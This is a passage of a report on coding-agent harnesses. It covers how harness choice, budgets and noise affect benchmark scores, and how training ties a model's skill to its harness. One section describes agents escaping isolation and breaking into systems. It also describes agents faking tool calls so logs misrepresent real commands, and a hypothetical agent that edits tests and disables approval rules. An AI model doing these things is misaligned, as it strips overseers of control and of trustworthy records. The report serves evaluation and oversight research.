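The rule for excluding bad runs can also change a comparison. In imec's tests, one or two agents in Pi repeatedly got stuck and produced gibberish until the system stopped them after four hours. The researchers left those runs out of Pi's figures. Excluding them is fair if the cause is a bug that Pi's developers will soon fix, but a user of the current version would pay for the stuck runs.

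Token budgets can affect scores more than any of the harness differences among current models. Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

Hardware and infrastructure also affect scores. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites an analysis by the company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, in which container resources and random seeds noticeably changed the pass rate even with the same model and harness. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comparison, Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node, and the grader crashed.

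Some combinations of model and harness cause technical errors that lower the model's score for reasons unrelated to its programming ability. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects* ran a compressed Qwen3.6 27B model in Codex CLI and encountered malformed tool calls and errors in reading the model's replies. The model solved 31 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in Codex CLI, after retries and manual repairs, and 38 in Pi. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the DeepAgents harness had nearly twice as many runtime errors with Kimi as with MiniMax on the same tasks, and none with Qwen.

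Harnesses also change from one release to the next, so a harness's name alone doesn't identify which version a study tested. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), for example, tested one Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code.

### How large a gap must be

Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so repeated runs give different results. *When Agents Fail* ran DeepSeek V4 Pro four times on 45 tasks in DeepSeek's own harness. The model solved 88.9% of the tasks in at least one run, but on average it solved 70.6% in a single run.

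A confidence interval shows how large a gap must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 40% to 60%.

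The difference between two such scores is noisier than either score. If the two runs use separate sets of tasks, the gap has to exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.139$$

or about 14 points.

Running both harnesses on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because tasks with the same result in both add nothing to the gap. If the results differ on a share $d$ of the $n$ tasks, the gap has to exceed about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$ to be significant at the 5% level. With the 13% that Dickson reports, the threshold for 100 tasks is about 7 points, so one harness would have to come out ahead on ten or eleven of the 13 tasks with different results.

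| Tasks | Minimum gap, separate tasks | Minimum gap, same tasks and 13% different results |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 731 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

The table assumes one run per task, and its second column assumes a success rate near 50%. Running each task more times reduces the noise from the model's random choices but doesn't make a small or unusual set of tasks more representative.

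*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a sixfold difference on SWE-Bench Mobile, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so these scores correspond to one solved task and six. If each score comes from a single run, the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level in an exact test.

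### Reading the leaderboards

The longer a list is, the more chance tends to widen the gap between its best and worst entries. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ranks 12 harness configurations, all with Kimi K3. Codex leads with 66.7%, while OpenCode and Hermes share last place with 50.0%. Each configuration had 30 attempts, for a total of 360, so Codex succeeded 20 times and the two in last place succeeded 15 times each.

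Chance could account for most of Runta's 16.7-point range. Suppose that all 12 configurations were equally good and that a second run changed 13% of the results, as in the study by Liu and Han. The random variance of a single result is half that rate, 0.065, so a score on 30 tasks would have a standard deviation of √(0.065/30), or about 4.7 points. The best and worst of 12 such scores are typically 3.3 standard deviations apart, or about 15 points.

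By the same calculation, the larger gaps that Korolev reports probably reflect real differences between the harnesses. With only 30 tasks, the scores of ten equally good harnesses would typically span about 14 points by chance, half of the 29 points reported for GLM-5.2.

Leaderboards that rank complete agents have the same problem with noise. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 of 500 tasks, and six more are within 14 tasks of them. It tests 29 pairs of neighboring entries near the top and can't establish a difference within any pair.

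Leaderboard scores are easier to compare when every model runs in the same harness, as in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But a leaderboard's standard harness can change over time. Future AGI points out that Scale's SWE-bench Pro leaderboard tested Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent and several newer models in mini-SWE-agent, so part of the apparent progress between them could come from the change of harness.

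Other leaderboards, such as joelniklaus's *Harness Leaderboard*, let users choose a model and compare harnesses for it. This is more useful to someone who has already chosen a model, since the best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another.

### When a poor harness hides what a model can do

Developers also use benchmark scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI says such measurements inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. A poor harness is dangerous because it makes a model appear less capable than it is. If a developer had to add safeguards once a model solved 40% of Terminal-Bench, the scores above would have required them for GPT-5 when it was tested in Codex CLI but not in mini-SWE-agent.

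Safety researchers call it under-elicitation when a test fails to draw out a model's full ability. On the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% in a harness built for this kind of work and 6.7% in the general-purpose AutoGPT, according to Gertler and colleagues. Later, according to Future AGI, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better in a harness based on Claude Code that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, declared CORE-Bench solved. Corrections to the grading also contributed to the improvement.

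OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, as Future AGI summarizes it, distinguishes controlled comparisons from tests of capability under strong elicitation. A controlled comparison gives every model the same conditions to find out which is better, and the uniform harness that CAIS uses suits this purpose. A test under strong elicitation uses the harness, tools and budget most likely to bring out a model's best credible performance. For this kind of test, evaluators should try several harnesses and large budgets, since an attacker can do the same.

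The small average differences in the previous comparisons are only limited reassurance for safety testing. The comparisons mostly used ordinary coding tasks, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of tasks solved at least once in four runs was 18 points above its average score.

The harness can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into some research systems belonging to the company and to third parties. OpenAI later developed a test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. Gertler and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the measured tendency could be more than 100 times lower in a production harness with its system prompt than in the research setup. They stress that the figure applies only to that test.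 A low score in the production harness is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a research harness without those protections.

### Reporting the model and harness together

Gertler and colleagues proposed a standard record of the harness in October 2026. It gives the exact model and harness versions and describes eight components. Their sample entry, based on Claude Code's documentation, includes details such as these:

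| Component | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | A main agent that plans first and can start subagents |
| Context and memory | Instruction files, memory across sessions, compaction near the context limit |
| Tools | The tools that are switched on and the versions of their definitions |
| Operational knowledge | The standing instructions and skills that apply |
| Sandboxing | The isolation software and its limits on files and network access |
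| Permissions | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden |
| Verification and monitoring | Tests, code checks and review before changes are saved |
| Runtime | Retries, saved progress, and a 120-second default limit on shell commands |

Bai and colleagues' five-part division of the harness, by comparison, has no separate category for sandboxes, permissions or time limits. These matter for interpreting scores. For example, mini-SWE-agent limits each command to 30 seconds. Sandboxing and permissions have separate entries because they fail in different ways. An agent can delete a user's files without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules can't contain a program that has escaped the sandbox.

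A harness can change while the agent works, so the proposal adds to the description of the released product a record of the configuration at the start of each run, every important change during it, and the final state. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval rule for that tool. Each change might look minor on its own, but together they remove most of the controls.

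The agent must not be able to edit this record. After the July incident, independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had shared ways of faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the real ones. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small fakes of this kind. Gertler and colleagues want the recording software to run outside the agent's reach, and they want auditors to compare its records with separate observations of the system.

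Other proposals go beyond describing the harness. Liu and Han recommend reporting any score difference between harnesses alongside the difference from simply rerunning the same one. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

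No law yet requires a common harness record. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify how to describe a harness that changes independently of its model. Companies may resist publishing details they consider trade secrets, so the proposal lets them keep source code and private prompts confidential while auditors check the originals. Gertler and colleagues expect companies to adopt the record mainly because leaderboards require it for entry and large customers require it before buying.

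## How training ties a model's skill to its harness

The gaps between harnesses in the previous section could have two causes. GPT-5 scored higher in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, which may be because Codex is a better harness for any model, or because OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tools like those in Codex. Every developer should use Codex if it is better for any model, but if the gap comes from training, they should keep each model in the harness it was trained in.

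### Good harnesses and familiar harnesses

Some harnesses suit a model better than others, regardless of its latest training. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested six versions of Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. The six were the original model, a fine-tuned version, and four versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning on attempts from all four harnesses. On average, they solved 2.1% of tasks in Aider, 5.1% in SWE-agent, 7.2% in Qwen Code and 9.3% in OpenHands, and the order was the same for every version. The gap between the best and worst harness was 7.13 percentage points, compared with 0.91 between the best and worst version of the model.

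The harness also affected how the model worked more than the training did. Le and colleagues labeled each turn by its main action, such as searching, editing or testing, and measured how much the mix of actions changed on a scale from 0 bits (identical mixes) to 1 bit (no overlap). Moving a model to another harness changed the mix by 0.17 to 0.35 bits. In a fixed harness, the fine-tuned model and one of the reinforcement learning versions differed by at most 0.003 bits. But success rates were very low, and the training raised them by less than a point on average, so a stronger training run might change behavior more.

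A harness that works for one model can fail with another. Seed-Coder-8B solved 5.0% of the tasks in a minimal loop but only 0.6% in SWE-agent, while Qwen3-8B solved about 4% in both. In OpenHands and Qwen Code, all of Seed-Coder's attempts ended in a harness error. These two models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

### The two-by-two comparison

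Isolating the effect of training takes four scores. The experimenter tests the model before and after training, each time in the training harness and in another one. Yu and colleagues did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and ZeroClaw, a lightweight version of OpenClaw. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's successful attempts in ZeroClaw and then applied reinforcement learning in the same harness. These are its pass@1 scores on ClawEval, the set of everyday tasks:

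| Model | ZeroClaw (used in training) | Codex (not used) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 12.2 | 20.3 |
| After training | 46.0 | 16.8 | 29.2 |
| Gain | 13.5 | 4.6 | **8.9** |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction:

$$I = (T_A - U_A) - (T_B - U_B)$$

$T$ and $U$ are the scores of the trained and untrained model, $A$ is the training harness, and $B$ is the other harness. The trained model's scores in the two harnesses differ by 29.2 points, but the untrained model's scores already differed by 20.3, so training added only 8.9 points to the gap. An experimenter who tested only the trained model could mistakenly attribute the whole gap to training.

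An interaction of zero would mean that training helped equally in both harnesses. A positive interaction means that it helped more in the harness the model practiced in. The model can still improve in the other harness, as it did here.

The result also depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. The score rose by a similar percentage in both harnesses, 42% in ZeroClaw and 38% in Codex. Suppose the probability of success is the probability of operating the harness correctly multiplied by the probability of solving the task. Training that improved only task-solving would then raise every score by the same percentage, but would add fewer points in a harness the model struggles to operate. Much of the 8.9-point interaction could therefore come from trouble the model already had with Codex before training.

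Song and colleagues' experiment with OpenClaw and a white-box loop avoids most of this ambiguity, because the untrained model scored about the same in both harnesses (45.11 and 41.69). Their scores give two more complete comparisons:

| Trained in | Also tested in | Gain in training harness | Gain in the other harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | Codex | 13.5 (42%) | 4.6 (38%) | 8.9 |
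| ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | 13.5 (42%) | 3.3 (29%) | 10.2 |
| White-box loop | OpenClaw | 18.2 (44%) | 5.2 (12%) | 13.0 |
| OpenClaw | White-box loop | 17.5 (39%) | 9.7 (23%) | 7.8 |

The last two rows show a clearly larger gain in the training harness on both scales. This is the best evidence here that training ties part of a model's skill to its harness, although the OpenClaw model's gain also reflects some fine-tuning on recorded attempts.

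An interaction is harder to measure than a gap between two scores because it combines the random errors of four. With separate sets of 100 tasks, the 14-point threshold from the previous section rises to about 20 points. Using the same tasks for all four scores lowers the threshold, but Yu and colleagues give no margins of error for their comparison.

The maker of an "untrained" model has usually already trained it on some tools. Xu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in Qwen Code, its maker's own harness, and in Codex. Over the first ten training steps, it succeeded in 61.6% of its attempts in Qwen Code and 9.5% in Codex. Over the last ten, the figures were 66.0% and 54.5%. Most of the gap closed, but Xu and colleagues tested each trained model only in the harness it was trained in, so their results don't show whether the model learned to use Codex or to program better.

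Training can change which harness is best. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit a base harness in various ways, each meant to repair one kind of failure. They compared these variants with the base harness as a small Qwen model trained on AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps. With some variants, the model solved more tasks than with the base harness at first, but fewer later in training. A likely reason is that each repair also caused some new failures. Once the model had learned to avoid the original mistake by itself, the repair no longer helped but still caused those new failures.

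### The tools that gpt-oss expected

OpenAI's gpt-oss models show in detail what a model can retain from the tools it was trained with. OpenAI released the weights of two versions in 2025, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It reported that the larger one solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 26%. OpenAI's paper gives few details about the harness or tools used to get the 62.4% score.

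Mavrin (2026, *In harmony with gpt-oss*) looked for the cause in the leaderboard's logs. The larger model had called `apply_patch`, the Codex editing tool, 860 times, although the leaderboard's harness had no such tool. When Mavrin added the Codex version of the tool, these failures disappeared.

He reasoned that if the model called one missing tool out of habit, it might reveal others in the same way:

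1. He gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call anyway. The most common were `container.exec`, which runs a command, and `repo_browser.print_tree`, which lists a directory.
2. He used more specific prompts to find out what arguments each tool takes.
3. He asked the model 160 times to list its tools, and compared the names in its answers with the calls it had actually made.
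4. He told it to call each tool by name, and kept the arguments that appeared consistently.
5. He defined the recovered tools properly and measured how often the model used them.

The third step was necessary because the model also makes up tools. Its lists contained more than 170 tool names. The model never called `delete_file`, which appeared in 8.8% of the lists, but it called `apply_patch` eight times, even though only 2.5% of the lists included it. The tools it called were therefore a better guide to its training than the tools it listed.

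Besides the patch tool and the command line, Mavrin recovered tools for listing directories, searching and opening files. Defining these tools raised the model's use of the directory tool from 29.4% to 98.6% on prompts that asked it to explore a project. But this worked only when the definitions were in the system message. When Mavrin put them in the developer message, as OpenAI's guide recommends, the model didn't use the tools reliably.

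The message format was also unusual. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, which has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. Most software converts these messages to a more common format called Chat Completions, which can distort them. Mavrin wrote a harness, based on mini-SWE-agent, that reads and writes Harmony directly. With this harness and the recovered tools, the 20-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's published scores:

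| Benchmark | Reasoning effort | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Medium | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, with tools) | Medium | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

At high effort, the model often ran out of context on the coding tasks. Mavrin restarted those attempts until the model finished, which may have raised its coding score somewhat.

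These results don't establish how much the tools contributed, because Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together. Two more runs would separate their effects, one with the recovered tools in the common format and one with ordinary tools in Harmony. The 26% score and the 860 calls also come from the larger model, while the reproduced scores come from the smaller one. Mavrin assumes that the smaller model would do no better than 26% in the leaderboard's harness, but didn't test it there.

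There is also no comparison model. Convenient search and editing tools might help any model, so part of the improvement could come from a better harness. The calls to a missing tool are harder to explain without training. But neither those calls nor OpenAI's documentation of the tool shows whether that training was reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on recorded examples.

### Three forms of overfitting

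Training can tie a model to its harness in more ways than teaching it particular tool names. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes three forms of overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training conditions instead of a more general skill. It doesn't measure them, but the `stats.py` task illustrates how each could cause a failure.

Action-format overfitting is a model's tendency to keep writing tool calls in the format its training harness used. For example, a model trained to make structured function calls may be moved to a harness that only accepts commands in a block of code. The model may choose the correct edit but write it as a function call, which the new harness can't parse, so the file stays unchanged.

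Context-structure overfitting affects how the model reads its history. If the latest test result always came at the end of the prompt during training, the model may learn to look for it there. Another harness might put a summary or reminder after the result, and the model could then overlook a failed test.

Control-flow overfitting affects when the model plans, checks its work and stops. If the training harness always prompts the model to review its work before accepting a final answer, then in a harness without that prompt, the model may edit `stats.py` and finish without running the tests.

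Format errors are the easiest to detect because the harness reports calls it can't read. The other two kinds of error look like carelessness or poor judgment, so a developer who counts only malformed calls could wrongly conclude that a model has adapted well to a new harness.

Bai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on which form matters most. They compared a model trained in one harness with another trained in 18, using a judge model to rate both on the same 200 tasks in each of 18 unfamiliar harnesses. The single-harness model was furthest behind in keeping track of its progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors, less far behind in handling the tool interface, and least behind in reading tool results. This suggests that context and control flow caused more trouble than format. But keeping track of progress and recovering from errors are also general skills,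 so the model trained in 18 harnesses may have been a better agent overall.

A more direct test would change one part of the harness at a time. Bai and colleagues' 243 harnesses would allow this, since many pairs of them differ in only one of the five parts.

### From one plain harness to 18 unfamiliar ones

Bai and colleagues also measured how well single-harness training carries over. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in the harness that combines the plain versions of all five parts. They then tested it in 18 combinations of altered parts and in Claude Code. The scores on ClawGym-Bench were:

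| Model | Training harness | Average of 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 34.80 | 37.56 |
| After training | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |

The trained model scored 11.70 points lower in the unseen harnesses than in its training harness, and 13.80 points lower in Claude Code. It still scored higher than before training, by 13.32 points in the unseen harnesses and 8.46 in Claude Code.

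The interaction can't be calculated without the missing score, but Song and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate. Their white-box loop had the same kinds of tools as Bai and colleagues' plain harness, and a similar untrained Qwen model scored 41.69 in it. If the untrained model would have scored about the same in the plain harness, training added about 18 points there. The interaction would then be about 5 points for the unseen harnesses and 10 for Claude Code.

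By this estimate, the model already scored about 7 points lower in the altered harnesses before training. These harnesses may be inherently harder, since some contain decoy tools or discard much of the history, but a model can still score well in them. The model trained in 18 harnesses, which the next section discusses, scored 59.63 in the plain harness and 58.60 in the unseen ones. The single-harness model therefore scored lower in the altered harnesses because it lacked skills that it could have learned.

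In Claude Code, however, even the model trained in 18 harnesses scored only 49.62, 10 points below its score in the plain harness. So most of the single-harness model's loss there can't come from training in just one harness. Claude Code may suit this model poorly, or it may differ too much from anything in either training run.

Training in the plain harness made a model slightly worse in Claude Code in two of 12 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two training algorithms and three benchmarks. On JobBench-Easy, a set of professional tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 6.78 to 5.79, even though its average in the 18 unseen harnesses rose from 7.16 to 10.24. On PinchBench, a set of practical tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.48 to 50.25. Both declines are small enough to be due to chance, and neither occurred when Bai and colleagues trained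 with PPO.

Training can also lower a model's score in the harness it was trained for. In *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*, a developer fine-tuned a Qwen model for Pi, and the number of Terminal-Bench tasks it solved in Pi fell from 38 to 25 out of 89. Possible causes include poorly exported recordings and the lack of reasoning in the examples. Someone who tested the model only in a different harness might have wrongly attributed the drop to the change of harness.

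### When the harness does part of the thinking

*Playing with Fire* (2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found a much worse failure. It used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and have to work out what they hold from hints. The researchers trained and tested models in three harnesses, which differed in how much of the game's state they displayed and how much reasoning they left to the model.

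A model with 4 billion parameters improved greatly at a game in the harnesses that gave it the most information, but its skill didn't carry over to another harness that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in a single harness sometimes made the model worse in another that it had also trained in. A similarly trained model with 120 billion parameters improved in all the harnesses that the researchers had kept out of its training.

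The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's greater skill at Hanabi before reinforcement learning began. This is plausible because if a harness displays what a player can deduce about each card, a model can learn to choose good moves without learning to make the deductions itself. It would then lack a skill it needs in a harness that doesn't display them, unless it could already make the deductions before training.

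Hiding part of the game's state makes the task itself harder, whereas renaming a tool leaves the task unchanged. A similar problem could arise in coding if the training harness always located the relevant files and the new harness left this to the model.

### Model size, task or similarity?

Yu and colleagues conclude that training in one harness already generalizes to others, while KAT-Coder's developers and Bai and colleagues emphasize overfitting. Yu and colleagues find that the trained model does better than the untrained one in the same unfamiliar harness. Bai and colleagues point to how much better a model does in unfamiliar harnesses if it has trained in many. Both findings can be true, and the data differ less than the conclusions. In the four complete comparisons above, the gain in the other harness was between about a quarter and just over half of the gain in the training harness.

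The Hanabi result is harder to reconcile with the rest, because the smaller model's skill didn't transfer at all to the more demanding harness. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain this, since Bai and colleagues' larger model didn't transfer better than their smaller one. After training with GRPO in the plain harness, the 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 4.1 points across three benchmarks in Claude Code, while the 30-billion-parameter model gained 3.4. With PPO, the gains were 8.3 and 4.4 points. However, the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so the two are closer in size than they appear.

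Skill before training is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is also mixed. It fits the 4-billion-parameter model's decline on JobBench-Easy, since that model could barely do those tasks before training. But the 30-billion-parameter model declined on PinchBench, the benchmark where it had scored highest before training.

The type of task probably explains more of the difference. In the office and coding experiments, the model could get the same files and facts through any of the harnesses, even if it had to use unfamiliar tools. In Hanabi, changing the harness also changed how much the model had to work out for itself.

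Similarity between harnesses may matter too, but its effect is difficult to measure. A model trained only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight version of OpenClaw, gained less in OpenClaw (3.3 points) than in Codex (4.6 points), despite the similarity. However, OpenClaw was also harder for the model to learn. Another model, which Yu and colleagues trained in all three harnesses, gained 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex. Training in ZeroClaw alone therefore achieved 35% of that gain in OpenClaw and 23% in Codex, a larger share in the more similar harness.

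Bai and colleagues' results suggest that it also matters what the training harness demands of the model. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model separately in four of their own harnesses and in OpenClaw, then tested each version in Claude Code. These are averages over the three benchmarks:

| Training harness | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.5 |
| Plain | 28.6 |
| Altered harness 1 | 36.1 |
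| Altered harness 2 | 33.1 |
| Altered harness 3 | 32.7 |
| OpenClaw | 33.4 |

The plain harness gave the worst result. OpenClaw did better, which fits the idea that one full product is better preparation for another. But the best of the five was an artificial harness with renamed tools, decoys, extra text around the results, a heavily shortened history and compulsory progress checks. There, the model can't rely on familiar tool names or on finding every earlier result in its history, so it has to read the tool definitions and keep track of its own progress. Both skills are also useful in Claude Code.

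## Training across many harnesses, or adapting to one

The last experiment suggests that a demanding harness prepares a model for Claude Code better than a plain one. A mixture of harnesses might do better still, because the model could rely on even fewer fixed details. Other developers instead accept that a model does best in the harness it was trained in, and train a small set of extra weights for each harness people use.

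### Choosing 18 harnesses out of 243

Bai and colleagues call the first approach Harness Scaling. It draws on the 243 combinations of harness parts described in the first section. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the altered parts, under instructions to change one part at a time and keep the task the same.

The researchers wanted a much smaller training set that still represented all 243 fairly. The principle is easier to see with three parts and two versions of each, which make eight possible harnesses. Four of them are enough:

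| Harness | Tool names | Tool output | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | Raw | Full |
| B | Familiar | Wrapped in extra text | Shortened |
| C | Altered | Raw | Shortened |
| D | Altered | Wrapped in extra text | Full |

Any two columns contain each of the four possible combinations exactly once, a property called pairwise balance. For example, familiar names appear once with raw output and once with wrapped output. Two harnesses, one plain and one with everything altered, would also include every version, but altered names would then always come with a shortened history. The model might learn to treat altered tool names as a sign that part of its history is missing, which would mislead it in a harness like D.

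Each of the five parts has three versions, so any two parts have nine combinations of versions. Each combination must appear equally often, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. Nine harnesses are too few, because a theorem about such designs requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11. The smallest possible number is therefore 18. In the set that Bai and colleagues used, each version of a part appears six times, and each combination of versions from two parts appears twice.

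Each task runs in two of the 18 harnesses. The trainer picks the first at random and pairs it with the harness that differs from it in the fewest parts, which in this set is always two. The plain harness, for example, is paired with one that has the same prompt, raw output and full history, but renames the tools and adds decoys, and also requires a plan and regular progress checks. The model attempts the task in one harness at one training step and in the other at the next, so GRPO only compares attempts made in the same harness.

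### Results in unseen harnesses

The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored as follows on ClawGym-Bench after GRPO training:

| Tested in | Trained in the plain harness | Trained in 18 harnesses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 59.82 | 59.63 | −0.19 |
| 18 unseen harnesses (average) | 48.12 | 58.60 | +10.48 |
| Claude Code | 46.02 | 49.62 | +3.60 |

Training across many harnesses barely lowered the model's performance in the plain harness, even though only about one in 18 training attempts took place there. The model apparently learned nearly everything from the other harnesses that it would have learned from the plain one.

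The unseen harnesses, where the gain was large, combined parts in new ways, but every version of every part had appeared in training. For example, the model had already trained with meaningless tool names and with a heavily shortened history. Claude Code is outside the family of 243 harnesses, so it is a harder test of generalization, and the gain there was about a third as large.

The advantage held for both model sizes and both training algorithms. These are the average gains over training in the plain harness, across ClawGym-Bench, JobBench-Easy and PinchBench:

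| Model and algorithm | Gain in unseen harnesses | Gain in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 9.80 | 8.65 |
| 4B, PPO | 3.57 | 2.47 |
| 30B, GRPO | 5.21 | 5.76 |
| 30B, PPO | 4.90 | 6.26 |

Training in 18 harnesses gave the higher score in all 24 comparisons behind these averages, although one difference was only 0.08 points. With GRPO, it also raised each model's average in OpenClaw by about four points.

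Bai and colleagues then asked whether it would be better to train in one real product. They trained models through OpenClaw and tested them in Claude Code:

| Training | 4B model in Claude Code | 30B model in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 12,800 OpenClaw recordings | 35.08 | 38.08 |
| Reinforcement learning through OpenClaw | 33.38 | 36.28 |
| Reinforcement learning in 18 artificial harnesses | 37.22 | 41.20 |

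Training in the 18 artificial harnesses produced higher scores than fine-tuning on recordings, but the margin was not useful on every benchmark. On ClawGym-Bench, the larger model scored 49.62 after training in the harnesses and 49.55 after fine-tuning. Most of its lead came from PinchBench, where it scored 59.78 and 51.52, respectively.

The size of the gain also depends on the comparison, because the plain harness was the easiest to beat. Training in the 18 harnesses beat training in the best single harness from the previous section by only 1.1 points in Claude Code, but by 5.1 points in the unseen artificial harnesses. A developer who happened to choose the right demanding harness could therefore get most of the benefit in Claude Code, but it would be hard to know in advance which one that was.

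The model's behavior also became more consistent. Bai and colleagues compared its rewards on the same tasks in two harnesses not used in training, which differ in four of the five parts. One has meaningless tool names and required progress checks. The other has a role-playing prompt, no set workflow, and a history cut to the last three turns plus a summary in a file. After training in 18 harnesses, the model earned higher rewards in both, and its rewards on each task differed less between the two.

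The better progress tracking and error recovery described in the previous section are a likely reason. However, GPT-5.4 rated each ability from 1 to 5 after reading the whole transcript, and a successful attempt may look better organized simply because it succeeded. The ratings therefore aren't fully independent of the scores they help explain.

### Why all 243 harnesses did worse than 18

The researchers repeated the training with several changes to the method, using the 4-billion-parameter model and GRPO:

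| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench: unseen | ClawGym-Bench: Claude Code | PinchBench: unseen | PinchBench: Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness only | 37.33 | 38.96 | 45.60 | 40.95 |
| 3 that include every version once | 48.76 | 43.80 | 49.04 | 48.81 |
| 18 chosen at random | 47.90 | 42.78 | 51.28 | 48.74 |
| Balanced 18, one per task | 48.21 | 43.17 | 54.23 | 49.26 |
| Balanced 18, same one twice per task | 49.76 | 43.60 | 50.34 | 48.64 |
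| Balanced 18, two random ones per task | 50.46 | 43.17 | 53.20 | 50.23 |
| **Balanced 18, two similar ones per task** | **52.78** | **45.37** | **56.24** | **51.47** |
| Balanced 18, four similar ones per task | 49.56 | 41.99 | 53.90 | 50.04 |

Most of the improvement on ClawGym-Bench came from increasing the number of training harnesses from one to three. Training on three well-chosen harnesses gave slightly better results there than training on 18 random ones, so the number of harnesses matters less than whether they cover the important differences among harnesses.

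Training in all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training in the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test. Bai and colleagues used the same training budget for both and conclude that covering every combination isn't enough when the budget is fixed. The arithmetic supports part of this explanation. In 300 updates of 16 tasks each, the model works on 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness, which is about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243.

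Thin coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. In both sets, each version of a part appears in a third of the harnesses, and each combination of two versions appears in a ninth. The model therefore gets about as much practice with, for example, meaningless tool names in one set as in the other.

How tasks were paired with harnesses may also have contributed. In the full set, the harness most similar to a given one differs from it in only one part instead of two, so each task came with less varied harnesses. A longer run with all 243 harnesses would test the first explanation, and using harnesses from the full set that differ in two parts for each task would test the second.

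The best number of harnesses per task probably reflects a similar trade-off. With 4,800 task-harness pairings, using two harnesses per task allows 2,400 different tasks, while using four allows only 1,200. The extra variety within each task may not make up for having fewer tasks.

Many of these gaps are only one to three points. Each score averages three test runs, which doesn't show how much retraining the model would change the result. The order of the middle rows is therefore uncertain, but the plain harness is far enough behind in most columns that chance is an unlikely explanation.

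### Mixing real products

Song and colleagues trained one Qwen model jointly in two real harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code. It matched or beat models trained in either harness alone. A company that supports both products could therefore serve one model instead of two.

They calculate advantages separately for each harness, because the same task can be much harder for the model in one than in the other. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task in each harness, and succeeds six times in OpenClaw and twice in Claude Code. GRPO would give these advantages:

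| Attempt | Separate groups | One group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in OpenClaw | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Failure in OpenClaw | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| Success in Claude Code | +1.73 | +1.00 |
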